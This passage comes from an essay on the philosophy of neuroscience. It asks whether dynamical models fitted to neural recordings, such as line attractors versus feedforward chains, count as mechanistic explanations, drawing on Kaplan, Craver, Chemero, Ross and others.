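Kaplan and Craver also point out that Kelso and his colleagues later connected the finger model to populations of neurons in motor cortex, and take this as a sign that even Kelso sees the importance of mechanisms. Lamb and Chemero call this the "Scott Freaking Kelso Argument". They reply that the later model is still dynamical. It treats the cortex as a continuous sheet of interacting waves and pulses, and the pattern across the whole sheet constrains what each region does.

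Part of this dispute is about the word "mechanism". Lamb and Chemero reserve it for systems that divide into discrete parts with linear or weakly nonlinear interactions, and the sheet doesn't divide that way. Kaplan's test is much easier to pass. The model seems to pass it by having one region for the motor cortex, which drives the finger, and another for the auditory cortex, which responds to sound. The argument about nonlinearity doesn't apply to the two integrators, since both are linear.

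### The argument from counterfactuals

Chemero and Silberstein (2008), in *After the Philosophy of Mind*, hold that a model is a sufficient explanation, even if it doesn't list any of the system's parts, as long as it accurately describes what happened and predicts counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened under different conditions.

They illustrate this with an experiment by Oullier and colleagues, in which two people sat facing each other and moved their fingers up and down at a comfortable rate. With their eyes closed, the two moved out of phase. When they opened their eyes, they synchronized without being told to, and when they closed them again, they fell out of sync. The dynamical model accounts for this with a single parameter, whether the eyes are open. It leaves out the retina, the cortex and the muscles, but correctly implies that the pair wouldn't have synchronized with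 their eyes shut.

Zednik (2011) objects that cognitive scientists usually treat a lawlike regularity as something to explain, not as an explanation. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, offer a way to treat it as both. If Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer and it pops, the ideal gas law helps explain why, because it describes how a gas's volume changes with temperature. The law doesn't explain why gases obey it; that explanation has to describe their molecules.

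The same division applies to neural populations. If the flip-flop's flow field is right, it helps to explain why a particular pulse switched the memory and a weaker one didn't, but not why the population has two stable states. So even a mechanist can accept that a correct flow field explains some events and still insist that it doesn't explain the circuit.

The line attractor fitted to the chain gets some answers right on the counterfactual test. Doubling the input would double the running total in both circuits. But the totals would differ 1,000τ after the input, where τ is the time constant of a single neuron. The line attractor with an eigenvalue of 0.999 would still hold 37% of its total, while a chain of 500 patterns would hold nothing. The two circuits would also respond differently to a push along the dominant pattern, as described earlier.

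A model can therefore support many true counterfactuals about changes in the stimulus and still have the wrong flow field. Chemero and Silberstein's criterion doesn't specify which circumstances a model has to get right. For a claim about an attractor, those circumstances must include changes to the state itself, because an attractor is defined as a set of states to which nearby activity returns. The line attractor model fails this test when applied to the chain. A dynamicist would reject it because its counterfactuals about changes to the state are false, and a mechanist would reject it because the chain has no self-sustaining loop.

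When a model has the right flow field but no circuit, dynamicists and mechanists can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the model is a complete explanation. The three low-rank networks discussed earlier all follow dκ/dt = −0.1κ, and a dynamicist could reasonably say that this equation explains why each holds a signal ten times as long as a single neuron does. A mechanist would call the explanation incomplete, because silencing the same half of the neurons has a different effect in each network, and the equation predicts none of these effects. Chemero and Silberstein are pluralists, who think that dynamical and mechanistic explanations of one system answer different questions and that neither is more fundamental.

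### Explaining by leaving things out

Ross makes a stronger claim for abstract models, arguing that for some questions, adding the parts would make the explanation worse. Her example concerns a type of neuron, now called class I, that Hodgkin found in crabs in 1948. These neurons fire very slowly in response to a weak current and speed up smoothly as the current increases, whereas other neurons start abruptly at a higher rate. Class I neurons are found in crustaceans, rats and most of the mammalian cortex, but their molecular makeup varies enormously. There are more than 100 kinds of potassium channel alone, and a single neuron typically has over a dozen types of channel.

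Why do such different cells behave alike? In 1986, Ermentrout and Kopell proved that every model that moves from rest to firing through the same kind of transition can be transformed into a single equation:

dθ/dt = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)r

Here θ is a position on a circle, each full turn is one spike, and r is the input. When r is negative, the equation has a stable fixed point, where the neuron rests, and an unstable one, which is its threshold. The two points merge when r reaches zero. When r is positive, θ makes √r/π turns per unit of time. The firing rate therefore rises from zero and doubles when r quadruples.

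Ross argues that this equation fails Kaplan and Craver's requirement, because θ describes the behavior of the whole cell and r describes an input to it. Yet a model with all the channels of a rat neuron would explain only the rat neuron, not what rat and crab neurons have in common. Siegel and Craver deny that the mapping requirement implies that more detail makes a model better, although Ross quotes Kaplan coming close to claiming this in 2011. If mechanists no longer hold that view, much of the disagreement about detail goes away.

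Ross accepts that the equation by itself might merely describe or predict how class I neurons behave. In her view, it explains their shared behavior only together with the mathematics that derives it from the detailed models. A latent model fitted to recordings has no such derivation, so a good fit shows that its equation reproduces the recorded activity but not that the circuit reduces to it.

For the two integrators, we can attempt the derivation. Let s be the total activity in the simplest chain, measure time in units of τ, and let the input u enter the first pattern. Each pattern loses its own activity and passes the same amount to the next, so everything cancels except at the two ends:

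ds/dt = u − x_D

where x_D is the activity of the last pattern. For the line attractor, the total follows ds/dt = u − 0.001s. Until the signal nears the end of the chain, both are very close to ds/dt = u. This explains, in Ross's sense, why two such different circuits both keep a running total.

The shared equation doesn't correctly describe the circuit's attractors, though. Without input, ds/dt = 0 at every value of s, which looks like a line of fixed points, but the chain has only one fixed point, at zero. Summing the chain's activity adds behavior that the original model lacks, unlike Ermentrout and Kopell's transformation. The derivation shows this limitation because it includes x_D, which the simpler equation drops.

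Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, defend abstraction from within the mechanist position. They argue that an artificial neural network can be a mechanistic model of a brain if it is detailed enough to run and maps onto the brain in the same way that one animal's brain maps onto another's. No two animals have identical neurons, so a cell-by-cell mapping would fail even between animals. Their comparison between animals is a sensible way to decide how much detail to leave out. But if researchers test the mapping only on normal activity, they can't use it to distinguish the integrators, because a line attractor model reproduces the recordings from both. The mapping would also have to hold when researchers perturb the activity.

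### Is the simpler model more likely to be true?

When researchers choose the smallest number of latent variables that fits the data and then interpret the result as the mechanism, they come close to assuming that the simpler of two rival accounts is true. This is different from leaving detail out of a true account.

There is good reason to think simplicity helps with forecasting, since a model with fewer adjustable parameters is less able to fit noise. There is also a probabilistic argument that simplicity can be evidence of truth. Suppose one model allows only a single outcome and another allows ten, all equally likely. If the outcome that both allow occurs, the odds shift tenfold toward the stricter model. But the final odds also depend on how plausible each model was beforehand, and we don't know how often brains use line attractors or chains.

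It also isn't obvious which of the two is simpler. The table compares the classic line attractor, in which all 500 neurons are connected to one another, with a chain of 500 neurons in which each excites only the next.

| Measure | Line attractor | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Latent variables needed to describe the stored signal | 1 | up to 500 |
| Numbers needed to specify the wiring | 2 (neurons, weight) | 2 (neurons, weight) |
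| Connections | 249,500 | 499 |
| Reduction in the signal left after 50τ if every connection weakens by 1% | 39% | 39% |

The line attractor is simpler only by the first measure, the one researchers use to choose a model. An animal that had to build and maintain the connections might favor the chain. Over 50τ, the two circuits are equally sensitive to weak connections (last row), which may be unexpected because people often describe line attractors as more delicate. The line attractor is more fragile when connections are too strong, as described earlier.

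In the simulations described earlier, simpler models were only sometimes closer to the true mechanism. Small models had less invented activity than large ones when the recording determined the whole state, but larger models recovered the gates better in the simulated nerve cell. When only one neuron in the two-neuron chain was recorded, the simplest model was wrong. I'd treat a small latent dimension as weak evidence about a mechanism at best, and as almost none when much of the circuit was not recorded.

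### What a fitted model is good for

A fitted model that explains nothing can still be useful for making accurate predictions, summarizing data and designing experiments. Craver notes that scientists use models for these purposes as well as for explanation.

A latent model can summarize neural activity compactly. One second of activity from 182 neurons, counted in 5-millisecond bins, is 36,400 numbers. A model with ten latent variables and no inferred inputs replaces them with ten starting values and a set of equations shared by every trial. The summary loses the randomness of individual spikes, which researchers often don't need.

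Forecasts matter most for brain–computer interfaces, which translate neural activity into commands for a cursor or a robotic arm. The user needs the cursor to go to the right place, and a decoder can send it there even if its flow field is wrong. In the monkey study of corrected reaches, training on hand velocity as well as spikes made the decoded movements more accurate. This gain would be just as useful if the model's account of the motor cortex were false.

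This defense holds only while the device works under conditions like those in its training data. The simulated zebrafish showed how quickly an excellent forecast can fail when the stimulus changes. Designing a device that stimulates the brain is harder than designing one that only reads from it, because the designers need a flow field that correctly predicts how activity will respond to stimulation. The linear model of motor cortex that predicted a slow recovery from stimulation would have been a poor guide, however well it described normal reaching.

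Fitted models may be most valuable to science as sources of hypotheses. Experimenters used the line attractor fitted to the mouse hypothalamus to choose which five cells to stimulate and to predict the result. A false model can help in the same way. If researchers fitted a line attractor to the chain and pushed the activity along its dominant pattern, they would learn that the model was wrong.

Trouble starts when a paper reports the hypothesis as the finding. Suppose the recordings came from the chain and the fitted model has a high line attractor score. Here are five sentences that a paper might contain:

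| Sentence | True of the chain? |
|---|---|
| "A model with one slow variable accounts for the recorded activity." | Yes |
| "The fitted model has an approximate line attractor." | Yes |
| "Activity in this area keeps a running total of the input." | Yes, until the signal nears the end of the chain |
| "This area has an approximate line attractor." | No |
| "Recurrent excitation sustains the memory." | No |

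Replacing "the fitted model" with "this area" turns a true sentence into a false one. Wording such as "sustains", "generates", "implements" and "is governed by" also makes a causal claim. "Is consistent with a line attractor" is safer, but can still mislead if the paper doesn't say that the recordings are also consistent with a chain.

The title of the 2023 hypothalamus study, *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, presents the attractor as a property of the brain, although the paper itself is more cautious. A reader in 2023 who saw only the title would have mistaken a well-supported hypothesis for an established fact. The stimulation experiments published the following year made the title much easier to defend.
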